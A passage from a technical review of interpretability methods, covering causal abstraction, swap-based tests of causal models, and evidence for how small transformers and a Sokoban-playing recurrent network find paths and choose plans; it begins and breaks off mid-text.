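- They counted an input as explained if, for every vertex on the path, an unbroken chain of merges led from its token in the first layer to the final prediction.

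They did this for 2,000 inputs. The merging algorithm explained almost all of them in the trained networks, but not in an untrained control network. This is causal evidence that the merges contribute to the answer. Unlike a swap, however, the method does not predict which answer the network should give if a token receives another vertex's set. Saparov and colleagues note that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside merging on some examples.

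A causal model of this network has to let the amount each layer merges vary. If every merge combined the largest sets available, the reach would double from one edge to two and then four. The trained networks often merged smaller sets, because they had more layers than they needed and training didn't require them to merge efficiently. If the second merge extends the reach only from two edges to three, a swap test of "everything within four edges" can fail even though the network merges sets. A test for a single frontier that moves one edge out from the start per layer would also fail.

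The sets don't contain routes, and the algorithm doesn't measure how good a route is. The closest it comes to evaluation is checking whether the goal is in a neighbour's set. It then selects a neighbour that passes, so it doesn't need to compare two that do.

Learning this algorithm got harder as the graphs grew. Among eight-layer networks trained from 14 random starting points for each graph size, the share that learned the task fell towards zero. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, larger networks did not reliably need less training. Letting the network write out a depth-first search made the task learnable with three layers, but larger graphs were still harder.

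The choice of training graphs also mattered. Random graphs rarely require looking far ahead, and a network trained on them did badly on problems that do. A network trained on problems with up to 12 steps could also solve those with 13 or 14, but not longer ones. These small networks learned only this task, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of current language models.

Li and colleagues' experiments on tracking rearrangements also support merging over a step-by-step loop. The task has only one series of rearrangements to combine, so it doesn't involve plans or scores. Testing only the step-by-step model would have suggested that the networks don't track the order of the objects at all.

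Li and colleagues also found that the same network can learn different algorithms. They fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small language model, on series of 100 rearrangements. Changing only the order of the training data could determine whether it used plain merging or started with the even-or-odd shortcut. About half of the GPT-2 models learned each algorithm. Patching and probing always pointed to the same algorithm for a given model, but Li and colleagues describe these patterns as necessary for each algorithm, not sufficient. A high-level model that passes for one network therefore needs a new test after retraining, even if the task and architecture stay the same.

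### Choosing the nearest edge

A network can also find short paths without tracing them. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to output shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes. The networks were about 99.4% accurate on new graphs, while one-layer networks did not learn the task. Cohen and colleagues found no evidence of a traditional algorithm that builds up distances step by step.

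Layer 1 seems to place the edges on a map where edges that are close in the graph are also close together. The map resembles a spectral embedding, which takes its coordinates from the eigenvectors of a matrix describing which edges touch. In layer 2, some heads attend to the edges at the current node and others to the edges at the target. The proposed algorithm follows whichever edge at the current node is nearest on the map to an edge at the target.

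For example, the chain a–b–c–d has three edges, ab, bc and cd, and the first useful eigenvector gives them the coordinates 0.71, 0 and −0.71. To get from b to d, the algorithm compares the edges at b, which are ab and bc, with the only edge at d, which is cd. Edge ab is 1.42 from cd and edge bc is 0.71 from it, so the algorithm picks bc and moves to c.

This algorithm's candidates are the edges at the current node. It evaluates each edge by its distance from the target and selects the one with the smallest distance. By the loose definition at the start of this reference, this is a search over next moves, although the algorithm never computes where a move leads. A researcher who looks for a frontier in each layer and finds none might conclude that the network memorized its answers, while one who finds the distance scores might wrongly assume that it evaluates whole routes.

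The evidence is mostly correlational. Distances between edges in the network correlated with those in the spectral embedding at 0.92. When Cohen and colleagues ran the algorithm by itself, it found 99.32% of the shortest paths. But one coordinate per edge was enough for only about 80% of the graphs, and they used more for the others, so the high accuracy partly reflects the freedom to add coordinates.

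They also predicted that storing the full matrix would take at least as many numbers per token as the graph has edges, which can be 45 for a graph with ten nodes. Networks with 64 numbers per token learned the task. A network with 32 did not, but it did learn the task when the graphs had at most 25 edges. These results support the idea that the network stores a map of the edges, but they don't show that it chooses by distance. To show that, we would need to move an edge on the map and see whether the network then follows a different edge.

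*Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) shows why such a test is necessary. Its ten-layer transformers receive a number N, a base B and a position D, and output the digit at position D when N is written in base B. The obvious method is to divide N by Bᴰ, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. A probe at the token for D could read N/Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

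They then replaced what the output tokens read from D's token with what they read from it in another prompt. If the two prompts differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed, although the quotient did. If they differed only in D, the answer changed to the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. So the output tokens get the digit's position from D's token, not the quotient. A researcher who relied only on the probe would have wrongly reported that the output tokens get the result of a division from it.

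*MINAR* (2026) reports a circuit for Bellman–Ford, a standard shortest-path algorithm, in a graph neural network, where connected vertices exchange information directly. In each round, the algorithm compares the total distances of routes to each vertex through its neighbours and keeps the smallest. Each round therefore has candidates, scores and a selection step, but it selects the best way to reach each vertex, not a complete plan. Graph neural networks suit such algorithms, so the result doesn't show what a transformer would learn.

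### When the training graphs reward a shortcut

Ye and colleagues studied a simplified transformer that predicts only which vertices are connected. They looked in its weights for the algorithm and for the shortcut based on edge counts. The weights split into two parts, which they call channels. The algorithmic channel combines information only through shared neighbours, so each layer reaches further along real edges. The heuristic channel adds up information from the whole graph and implements the shortcut.

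The heuristic fails, for example, on a graph made of two separate groups of ten vertices, where each vertex is connected to every other vertex in its group. Every vertex has nine edges, so if the score for a pair is the product of their edge counts, every pair scores 81, whether or not the two vertices are in the same group.

They changed the training data and measured each channel's share of the weights. A one-layer network can handle distances of up to three edges. When every training graph was within this limit, the algorithmic channel's share grew to almost 100%. A limit of three also worked best. Networks trained on graphs with distances of up to four did poorly on separate chains, while a limit of two kept networks from generalizing to longer chains. Limiting the distances also worked for an ordinary two-layer transformer. After training only on graphs with distances of up to nine,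 it could handle the two chains of ten vertices on which it had failed before.

A few graphs beyond the limit did no harm. In the simplified network, predictions on the chains stayed perfect as long as the algorithmic channel made up more than roughly 90% of the weights. The algorithmic channel is another form of parallel merging, the heuristic channel is not search, and neither scores plans. Both can give the right answer on typical random graphs, so a swap test limited to such graphs could easily fail to distinguish them.

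Shortcuts based on edge counts also appeared in an experiment that was meant to exclude them. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained five versions of a four-layer transformer to identify which of two vertices could be reached from a root, using statements such as "A is B", each representing an edge. They tried to remove superficial cues from the graphs, but the correct vertex still tended to have fewer incoming edges.

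They then built pairs of graphs with the same path and the same correct answer, but with the edge counts of the two vertices reversed. This reversal strongly affected the accuracy of a network that answered directly and of one that first processed six meaningless pause tokens. A network that wrote out its reasoning relied instead on the edge counts of the root's immediate successors. All of these networks could do well on paths of three to six edges, the lengths used in training, but generalized poorly to paths of seven to twelve.

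### Repeating a step without writing it down

The other two networks in that experiment pass their final activations back into the first layer six times before answering, without producing any text. They generalized best to long paths. In the version that must answer from these six vectors alone, the vectors seem to track a frontier that moves out from the root.

To test this, Cheng and Zhang made a partner for each graph by exchanging the endpoints of two edges at a chosen depth, so that the root led to the other candidate. They then copied the vector after one of the passes from the partner's run into the original run. If the frontier has not reached the changed edges, the two vectors should be about the same, and the answer should not change. If it has passed them, the copied vector puts the frontier on the other chain, and the remaining passes should follow that chain to the other candidate.

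The results followed this pattern. Copying the vector after an early pass changed the answer only if the altered edges were close to the root. Changes further away affected the answer only when the vector was copied after a later pass. When the fourth edge of an eight-edge path was changed, the share of answers that switched to the partner's rose by up to 69.9 percentage points. Merely erasing the network's information would leave it choosing between the two answers at random, so only about half would switch.

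They also pruned the recurrent part of the network from 20 components to eight. The pruned version gave the same answer as the full network about 91% of the time on paths of seven to twelve edges, compared with 56% for random sets of eight components. The swaps still worked, with a peak increase of 63.9 points.

This is the strongest evidence here for a serial loop, but the loop doesn't advance exactly one edge per pass. Six passes were enough for paths of more than six edges, and accuracy hardly changed with five or seven passes. A causal model whose third variable must hold the vertices exactly three edges from the root could therefore fail, even though the frontier moves outward. At the end, several heads compare what the network has reached with the two possible destinations in the question to check which one is reachable. The network doesn't compare routes to them.

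Other networks write out each step of the search as a token. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the tree task if it first writes the path from the goal to the root and then writes it in reverse. One attention head finds the next node, and another tracks whether the network is going up or down the tree. Brinkmann and colleagues found the same climb across layers, but here it happens across tokens, so a test that looked for successive nodes in successive layers would find only one step.

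Depth-first search adds a choice at each step between going further and backtracking. In the two-layer design of *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), layer 1 supplies information about earlier vertices, and in layer 2 a head for moving forward competes with a head for backtracking. The high-level model needs a variable for each of these two moves and a rule for choosing between them. With extra layers, the network can also check before each move whether the goal is within a certain distance. The paper proves that training can produce the two-layer version under simplified conditions, with the first layer fixed in advance. It also notes that large trained models seem to search more approximately, using heuristics.

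## How does the level of detail change the verdict?

A path-finding network that merges sets of reachable vertices may fit the description "each layer combines sets" but not the more detailed "the second merge covers everything within four edges". Each test gives a verdict at one level of detail, so we need to know when that verdict also holds at another.

### Three ways to simplify a causal model

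In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define three operations that make a causal model coarser. Marginalisation drops a variable and links its causes directly to its effects. A variable merge replaces several variables with one whose value is the list of their values. A value merge treats several values of one variable as the same, for example by recording only whether a score is positive.

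Every alignment provably consists of a marginalisation, then a variable merge, then a value merge. In the hand-built network for matching shapes, the marginalisation drops the second layer. The variable merge then combines neurons 1 to 4 into one variable and neurons 5 to 8 into another. Finally, the value merge groups the values of each variable, so that four zeros count as True and every other pattern the network produces counts as False.

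This result describes how to build an alignment, but it doesn't guarantee that the simplified model behaves like the original. That requires every intervention allowed in the simplified model to produce matching values in both models. Geiger and colleagues call such a model a constructive abstraction, and "exact abstraction" means the same here.

Dropping an intermediate variable or merging variables can't break the match, because the simplified model computes the same values and only allows fewer interventions. But merging a variable's values can break the match, because a later rule may depend on the distinction that the merge removes. In the shape-matching network, two different shapes can give a sum of 1.617 or 1.581, but the answer is the same either way, so merging these two values is safe.

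### The maximum of two numbers

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the three operations with a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Y₃ = x₁ + x₂

output = ½ (Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃)

One of Y₁ and Y₂ is the difference between the two numbers, and the other is zero. Adding this difference to the sum of the two numbers and halving the result gives the output, which equals the larger number. For (5, 4), the output is ½ (1 + 0 + 9) = 5.

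They simplify this network by dropping Y₃, merging Y₁ and Y₂ into one variable, and then merging that variable's values until only two remain, "the first number is at least as large" and "the second is larger". The final model outputs x₁ in the first case and x₂ in the second.

With (5, 4) as the base and (3, 1) as the source, swapping Y₁ and Y₂ together gives:

| Model | Value from the source | Output |
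|---|---|---|
| Network | Y₁ = 2, Y₂ = 0 | ½ (2 + 0 + 9) = 5.5 |
| After dropping Y₃ | Y₁ = 2, Y₂ = 0 | 5.5 |
| After merging Y₁ and Y₂ | (2, 0) | 5.5 |
| After merging the values | "the first is at least as large" | 5 |

The arithmetic shows that the last model isn't a constructive abstraction of the network by the paper's own definition, although the journal version presents it as one. The printed formula for the value merge also mistakenly checks whether Y₁ is at least zero, which is always true of a ReLU output. Checking whether Y₂ is zero would fix the formula, but the swap would still give 5.5 in the network and 5 in the model.

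The mismatch is also common. The network and the last model agree only if x₁ − x₂ is the same in the base and the source, in which case the swap changes nothing. If all the numbers are random whole numbers from 1 to 10, this happens in 6.7% of swaps. The model would therefore have an IIA of 6.7%, even though it gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

This happens because a swap copies the whole activation, including distinctions that the high-level model leaves out. Here the network receives a difference of 2, while the model receives only the order. The network's output doesn't depend on the order, since (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same effect. The safe value merge keeps the size of the difference and discards which number is larger. The resulting model outputs half the sum of x₁, x₂ and the difference, so it predicts 5.5.

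A network can therefore find the highest of several scores without a selection step. The swap that Hindupur and colleagues ran on Qwen, from (60, 10) into (3, 10), can distinguish such a network from one that has a selection step. Qwen answered 3, but swapping Y₁ and Y₂ in this small network gives ½ (50 + 13) = 31.5.

### Choice, scores or ranks

We can simplify the three-plan model in similar ways. If we drop the three evaluations, S depends directly on the plans and the cost weight. This version is exact, and swapping in S from source A still gives "right". But it has no scores to swap, so we can't use it to test whether the network compares scores.

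Merging the three scores into one variable doesn't help. The scores affect the output only through the choice, S, so swapping all three together has the same effect as swapping S. If a researcher finds the scores but can't separate them, swapping them gives no better evidence of a comparison than finding and swapping only the choice.

Ranks look like a natural middle level, since the highest score wins whatever its size. The base's scores of 5, 4 and 2 become ranks 1, 2 and 3, and the best rank wins. On ordinary inputs the ranks and the scores always pick the same plan, but single swaps give different results:

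| Swap into the base | Scores after the swap | Output | Ranks after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E₂ from source A | 5, 3, 2 | left | 1, 1, 3 | left or right |
| E₂ from source C | 5, 9, 2 | right | 1, 2, 3 | left |
| E₁ from source B | 6, 4, 2 | left | 2, 2, 3 | left or right |
| E₃ from source B | 5, 4, 10 | straight | 1, 2, 1 | left or straight |

In source A, plan 2 has the highest score, so swapping in its rank produces two plans ranked first. The score model predicts "left" for this swap, while the rank model predicts nothing without a tie-breaking rule. Swapping in E₂ from source C separated search from all four rivals earlier, but with ranks, search also predicts "left", so the swap no longer separates it from them.

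Replacing one plan's rank with a rank from another input either leaves it unchanged or gives two plans the same rank. With three plans, a third of random swaps leave two plans tied for best. We could exclude those swaps, but the rest would make a poor test. If scores are independent draws from one distribution and first actions are random, a network that keeps exact scores would match the rank model on 90% of the remaining swaps, and a site with no effect on the output would match it on 89%.

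Replacing each score with its rank fails because a plan's rank depends on the other plans' scores. A score of 4 ranks second in the base but would rank first if the other plans scored 3 and 2. The same activation would then have to stand for two different ranks, which no alignment allows. We could instead merge the three scores and keep only their order. This is exact apart from ties, but then we can swap only the whole ranking, which again has the same effect as swapping S.

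Storing a yes-or-no answer for each pair of plans causes a similar problem. In the base, plan 1 beats plan 2, plan 2 beats plan 3, and plan 1 beats plan 3. In source A, plan 3 beats plan 1. Swapping only that answer into the base produces a cycle, so no plan wins.

### Which differences between scores matter?

We could instead merge the values of each score separately, for example by calling everything above 4.5 "high". Swapping in E₂ from source C would then give two high scores, and the labels would no longer show that 9 beats 5. Merging two values changes search's prediction whenever another plan's score can fall between them, so if scores can take any value, no such merge is exact.

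Unlike search, the threshold rule takes the first plan that scores above 2.5, so we can merge all scores above 2.5 without changing its prediction. This gives another way to distinguish the two algorithms. If we replace the base's E₁ with either 12 or 3, the threshold rule predicts "left". Search predicts "left" for 12 but "right" for 3, because of plan 2's higher score of 4.

Philosophers have a related criterion that a cause should be proportional to its effect. Geiger and colleagues cite Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to call crimson the cause, because the bird would also have pecked at scarlet. Under the threshold rule, a score of 5 corresponds to crimson and "above 2.5" to red. In the network for the maximum, the proportional cause is the size of the difference.

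Proportionality helps us choose the values of a variable, but it is a poor guide to which variables to include. If the effect is the network's output, replacing the winning plan with another that also goes left doesn't change the effect. The most proportional cause of "left" is then a stored answer of "left", and a model with only that variable wouldn't describe how the network chose. We avoid this problem only if we also want to explain why the answer was "left".

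There may also be no single correct level. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses constructive abstraction to explain what it means for a physical system to implement a computation. On that account, a network that implements the three-plan model with scores also implements the version with only the choice. Both models can then be correct descriptions of the algorithm the network runs, although only the more detailed one includes a comparison.

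An inexact model can still be useful if its errors are small or rare. Geiger and colleagues allow accuracy to be measured in ways other than the share of matching outputs. In one of their examples, a model adds only multiples of ten. If we round two numbers down to the nearest ten before adding them, the result is ten less than their true sum rounded down whenever the last digits carry. This happens in 45 of 100 combinations of last digits, so the average error is 4.5. For search, rounding scores to whole numbers hides which option is best only if the top two scores round to the same number. Whole numbers could be the right level of detail for a network that treats 4.9 and 5 as equal.

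### What carries over to another level

Exact abstractions compose. If the model with scores is an exact abstraction of the network, and the model with only the choice is an exact abstraction of the model with scores, then the choice-only model is also an exact abstraction of the network. We can check the second step on paper, without running more swaps. The successive versions of bubble sort form a similar chain.

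The reverse doesn't hold, because a pass for the choice-only model doesn't show whether the network compared scores, used a threshold or looked up the winner. And as the maximum and the ranks show, a coarser model can fail even when a finer one passes. So when a coarse model fails, the next step may be to add detail rather than abandon the algorithm.

When scores are imperfect, changing the level of detail can change the reported result even if the network stays the same. Suppose that swaps of S succeed 98% of the time and swaps of each of the three evaluations succeed 60% of the time. If we test all four variables equally often, the IIA is 69.5%. If we drop the evaluations, it rises to 98%. Reporting IIA separately for each variable shows where the difference comes from.

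Wu, Geiger and colleagues compared rival causal models in this way in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), an early study of a larger language model. They asked Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters, to say yes only if an amount was between two prices. Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly. They then wrote four causal models that each solve the task perfectly, and searched for these models' variables in Alpaca with a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many directions to use for each variable.

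| Model | Internal variables | Best IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | the same, and whether it is below the upper price | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | the midpoint between the prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | the two prices as a pair | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

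The following pair of inputs separates them. The base has an amount of 5.00 and a range of 2.00 to 8.00, and the source has an amount of 3.00 and a range of 4.00 to 9.00. Swapping in the source's left-boundary variable should give "no", because the source's amount is below its lower price. Swapping in the source's midpoint, 6.50, should give "yes", because the base's amount is 1.50 away from it, which is less than the base range's half-width of 3.00. Swapping in the source's range should also give "yes".

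The left-boundary model is the two-boundary model with one variable dropped. Wu and colleagues suggest that it has the higher IIA because aligning two variables at once is harder, so the difference isn't a reason to think that Alpaca checks only one boundary. The results for the other two models are also limited, because the main search covered only tokens from the amount onwards and would have missed a midpoint or a range that Alpaca stored earlier in the prompt.

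They also tested whether the left-boundary variable works for different prices. The directions they found with a range of 5.49 to 8.49 reached an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on a range of 2.51 to 5.51. This supports merging the amounts into "above" and "not above" the lower price, since the particular prices make little difference to the answer.

We can also choose how much of each run to compare. IIA compares only the final outputs, while the definition of an exact abstraction also compares the internal variables. For example, if we swap w from source A into the base, the activations for the three evaluations should translate into −1, 0 and −12, and the output should be "right". *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) proposes a stricter version that matches each high-level rule with its own piece of the network. The piece matched with the scoring rule would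 have to turn plans and a cost weight into scores by itself, whatever happens elsewhere in the network. The paper leaves open how often typical abstractions meet this condition.

### Covering more inputs or matching them better

A causal model can also be detailed on some inputs and coarse on others. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an IIA of 70% means that a model is mostly right or completely misleading. They build combined models that use a detailed description on the inputs where it works and the trivial model, which stores only the final answer, on the rest. They then measure the trade-off between the strength of the hypothesis, which is the share of inputs with a detailed description, and its faithfulness, which is its IIA.

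In the addition task, GPT-2 small adds three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. The network holds the three numbers separately up to layer 4, and by layer 11 only the trivial model fits. Between those layers, no detailed model fits perfectly. A model that adds the first two numbers first fits better than one that starts with another pair, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number when it processes the second.

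They study the trade-off at layer 7. For each causal model, they draw a graph with one point per input. Two inputs get a link of weight 1 if the swaps between them succeed in both directions, a link of weight 0.5 if only one succeeds, and no link if both fail. They then look for the largest group of inputs whose average link weight reaches a chosen level of faithfulness, assign that group to the model, and repeat the procedure with the remaining inputs. The search is greedy, so it adds the best-connected inputs first instead of checking every possible group.

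Combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%. At layer 10 in the logic task, one combination explained 88% of the 64 inputs at an IIA of 100%, more than the 75% mentioned earlier.

At an IIA of 80%, the advantage disappeared. In the logic task, every model covered all the inputs, including models with different internal variables, so an IIA of 80% couldn't distinguish between them. That level is easier to reach than it sounds because the answer in this task is always True or False, and many swaps should leave it unchanged.

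The coverage figures can also mislead because only swaps within a group count. If a combined model covers 48 of the 64 inputs in groups of 32 and 16, it explains 75% of the inputs but only about 31% of the pairs. The procedure chooses the groups after seeing which swaps succeed, so each group is only a list of inputs on which a model happened to work. To test a hypothesis on new inputs, we would first need a rule for what those inputs have in common, such as "the network adds the first two numbers first if the first number is at most 3."

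### Can the level be learned from data?

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* tries to learn the high-level model from the activations, without a hypothesis from an expert. It assumes that neurons influence one another through a small number of hidden factors. Let A be a table with Aᵢⱼ = 1 if neuron i influences neuron j. The method looks for two smaller tables, Q and R, such that

Aᵢⱼ = 1 exactly when Qᵢₖ = 1 and Rⱼₖ = 1 for some factor k.

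Here Qᵢₖ = 1 means that neuron i feeds into factor k, and Rⱼₖ = 1 means that factor k feeds into neuron j. The factors are the variables of the high-level model. Many pairs of tables can produce the same A, so the paper assumes that each factor has at least one neuron that feeds only into it and at least one neuron that receives input only from it. The paper proves that the factors are then unique, apart from their order.

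In simulations where the true factors were known and a perfect match was possible in theory, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. The paper then tried the method on five small networks, each with 96 hidden neurons, trained to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. With three factors, the learned model scored 0.72 against the expected concepts, such as divisibility by 2, on a measure of dependence that runs from 0 to 1. It scored 0.07 against irrelevant concepts, such as divisibility by 7.

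The match was uneven. One factor had a correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, but divisibility by 3 reached only 0.32 on the measure of dependence. The networks may use a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million, the range they were trained on. The paper does not test whether changing a factor changes a network's behaviour as the learned model predicts, and leaves that to future work.

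The researcher has to choose the level of detail, because this method needs the number of factors as an input. For the three-plan model, one factor could represent the choice alone, but representing the three scores as well would need four. Even under favourable assumptions, the method also can't distinguish a score from the same score multiplied by −1, so we would need further tests to find out whether higher means better. Under weaker assumptions, any one-to-one relabelling of the values fits equally well.

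In Muratore and Mathis's method, the investigator sets the level of detail by listing the possible answers. A question with four options gives a variable with four possible values, much like S. The method then learns which activations carry that variable.

One of their experiments shows what we lose if we keep only the top option. Gemma-2 2B answered science questions with four options each. They trained the method with different targets. One target was the network's full set of probabilities for the four options. A second kept the top option and its probability but treated the other three as equal. A third kept only the top option. They then swapped the learned part of the activation between new questions and checked whether the answer changed to match the question the activation came from.

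The differences were clearest on 111 pairs where the network had answered the source question wrongly. The answer followed the source in 85.9% of these pairs with the full probabilities, 84.7% with only the top option's probability, and 79.3% with only the top option. Most of the benefit came from the network's confidence in its top option, and little from its ranking of the others. The first and last figures differ by only about seven pairs, so this is modest evidence. The test also used the probabilities of answers, which needn't match internal scores for plans.

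A third approach starts from a rough hypothesis and adds detail where it fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses the results of swaps between pairs of inputs to separate the inputs that a causal model explains well from those it doesn't. Comparing the two groups can reveal a distinction or variable missing from the causal model. In a toy logic task, repeating this procedure recovered a high-level model from scratch.

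The same approach could help with a search model. If most failed score swaps occur when the top two scores are less than 0.5 apart, the network may be rounding its scores, and we could test a model that rounds them too. If the failures occur mainly when the third plan should win, the network may compare only the first two plans. We would need to test either idea on new pairs, since we chose it to fit the old ones.

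## What if the network does not keep plans and evaluations apart?

The three-plan model has one variable for a plan and another for its score. In December 2023, Garriga-Alonso proposed looking for candidate plans and their evaluations in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues have since worked out much of how that network chooses its moves. It represents plans, but the same activations mark a box's route and determine whether the network chooses that route, so a researcher can't copy a plan without also copying its evaluation.

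### The network and its extra time

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board with walls in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez and colleagues designed the network in 2019. It has three layers with 32 channels each, and a channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. Each layer computes a square's new value from the 3 by 3 block around it, using small tables of weights, called kernels, that are the same everywhere on the board. Before every move, the network applies its three layers three times, for nine rounds of computation. It carries its activations over to the next move. Information can travel only one square per round, except for a rough summary of the whole board.

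The network plays better with extra time. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), later revised and retitled *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reports that the network solves an additional 4.7% of levels if it is shown the first position ten times before it has to move. An earlier paper from the same group, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), reports the same gain for six extra steps and slightly less for sixteen. It also reports that the player often walks in circles at the start of a level, although every move slightly reduces the reward. Forcing the player to stand still for six steps eliminated about 75% of the circles in the first five moves, so the network seems to walk in circles to gain time.

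Extra time would help a search, but it would also help a long chain of heuristics that needs more than nine rounds to finish. We have to look inside the network to tell the two apart.

### What the probes found

Bush and colleagues trained their own copy of the network. Their probes decode maps that give a direction for each square, such as the direction in which the next box will leave it. To see how these maps develop, they made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers. Over those passes, the maps predicted the player's later behaviour better and better. They grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often in several places at once, which Bush and colleagues compare to a parallel bidirectional search. In one level, the network's plan for a box changed from one target to another.

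They also steered the network in 200 levels that had a short and a long path for the player. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short path, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Steering at the third layer made the player solve the level by the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. In another 200 levels, they used the same method to steer a box onto a longer route and succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random vectors.

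This is good evidence that the network acts on the map. It doesn't show how the network compares routes, because the three-plan model predicts the same switch whether adding "never" removed the short route from the candidates or lowered its score.

### From fragments of a path to a move

Taufeeque and colleagues then studied the weights. They labelled the 96 channels by hand and found 20 that track the movement of boxes, 10 that track the player's, and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, some hold the next move or the positions of targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

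A box channel for "down" is active on a square if a box will leave that square downwards. Suppose a box has to get to a target that is below it and to the right. A plan for this box develops roughly as follows:

1. Kernels that read the board activate a few squares leading away from the box and a few leading into the target.
2. Other kernels extend these fragments by one square at a time in the same direction, forward from the box and backward from the target. Weaker kernels add turns, so a path tends to run straight until something blocks it.
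3. Walls and targets add negative values, which stop the path from growing through or past them.
4. If a path runs into a wall, the negative value spreads back along it through the same kernels. This weakens the path until another branch can replace it.
5. At each square, the channels for different directions inhibit one another, so the most active direction suppresses the rest.
6. The surviving box path is copied into the player's channels, which also find a way to the box. The network then reads off the next move at the player's square.

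They tested several of these steps by changing the network. To test step 4, they made the negative values positive in cases from 512 levels where a path had just lost more than half of its activation. The neighbouring part of the path then kept its activation in 85.1% of cases in channels for the distant future and 48.9% in channels for the next few moves. The second figure may be lower because negative values in those channels also have other uses, such as the competition in step 5. To test step 5, they built a single level with two equally good routes and removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels. Both routes stayed active.

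Another experiment tested whether the path channels hold the plan from one move to the next. The researchers replaced the activations of a group of channels with what the network would compute from the previous position alone, starting from a blank state. This erases what the channels had built up over earlier moves but keeps what they can compute quickly. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

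They then edited the channels to change the player's next action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels but only 53.2% for the player channels. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the player channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and that their test included cases where it was. Editing the channels that hold the next move worked about 99% of the time, as we would expect for channels so close to the output.

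A network that carries its plan over from move to move may also need fewer layers. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) tested related networks on Sokoban. The best network with memory had four layers and earned more reward than the best one without memory, which had eight.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kind of path channels and extension kernels, and most also showed mutual inhibition, so the mechanism doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run.

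### Where are the plan, the score and the choice?

Suppose we write this as a search model, with the route that starts downwards as plan 1 and the route that starts to the right as plan 2. The network can represent both plans at once because each direction has its own channels, and those for "down" and "right" can be active on the same square. The probes didn't show this because they gave only one direction per square.

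The network can also store two directions for the same square, to be used at different times. If two boxes will cross a square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second direction until the first box has passed. Long-term channels are not part of the competition between directions, so if "right" and "down" are both active at a square, one may be a plan for later. A search model that treated every active direction as a candidate would mistake that later move for an alternative to the first.

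The scores are harder to find. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations of the path channels work like a value function (a rule that estimates how good an option is) because they determine which paths the network keeps. But the same activations also represent the path itself, so if we lower them to give plan 1 a worse score, we erase plan 1.

Nor does the choice have a variable of its own. A simplified calculation shows how a winner can emerge without one. Let "down" start at 0.60 on the box's square and "right" at 0.50. In each round, a direction's new value is 1.5 times its old value minus half the value of the other direction, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

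| Round | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

The difference doubles in every round until only "down" is left. The numbers change from something like two scores into something like a choice, without any one round being the selection step.

The mechanism described above also has no whole plans. Suppose a box's path to its target has three forks with two branches each, giving eight possible routes. A search over whole plans would need eight plans and eight scores. This mechanism needs only the branches, because it chooses between them at each fork. Nothing in it represents a whole route, and it never compares the eight routes.

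We can't recover the eight-plan model by merging variables either, because two routes that take the same branch at a fork share that branch's squares, and an alignment can't assign the same neurons to two variables. If there are only two routes and they share no squares, we can merge each route's squares into one variable. But that variable holds both the route and its strength, so there is still no separate score to swap.

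### Why short routes win

Shorter routes usually win in this network, and the mechanism suggests that this is because they connect first. If a path grows by one square from each end per round, a route of 7 squares is complete after four rounds and a route of 13 squares after seven. The short route then becomes stronger and suppresses the long one. A natural search model, in which each plan's score is minus its length, would also favor shorter routes, but for a different reason.

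Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with routes of these lengths. They set the network's starting activations by hand so that each route lacked only its last two squares. The network completed both routes and then kept the 13-square one, which had reached the target with higher activation because straight paths extend more strongly. When they left three squares missing on the long route and two on the short one, the network kept the short route.

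Of their experiments, this one comes closest to a swap that separates the two kinds of model. It counts against a score based on total length, at least in this level, but not against separate scores in general. A model that scored each plan by its number of missing squares, and broke ties in favour of straight paths, would predict both results.

### A variable for every square

The alternative is a high-level model with a variable for each square, direction and tick (one pass through the three layers). Let aₜ(x, d) be the strength at tick t of the plan to push a box off square x in direction d. A simplified rule is:

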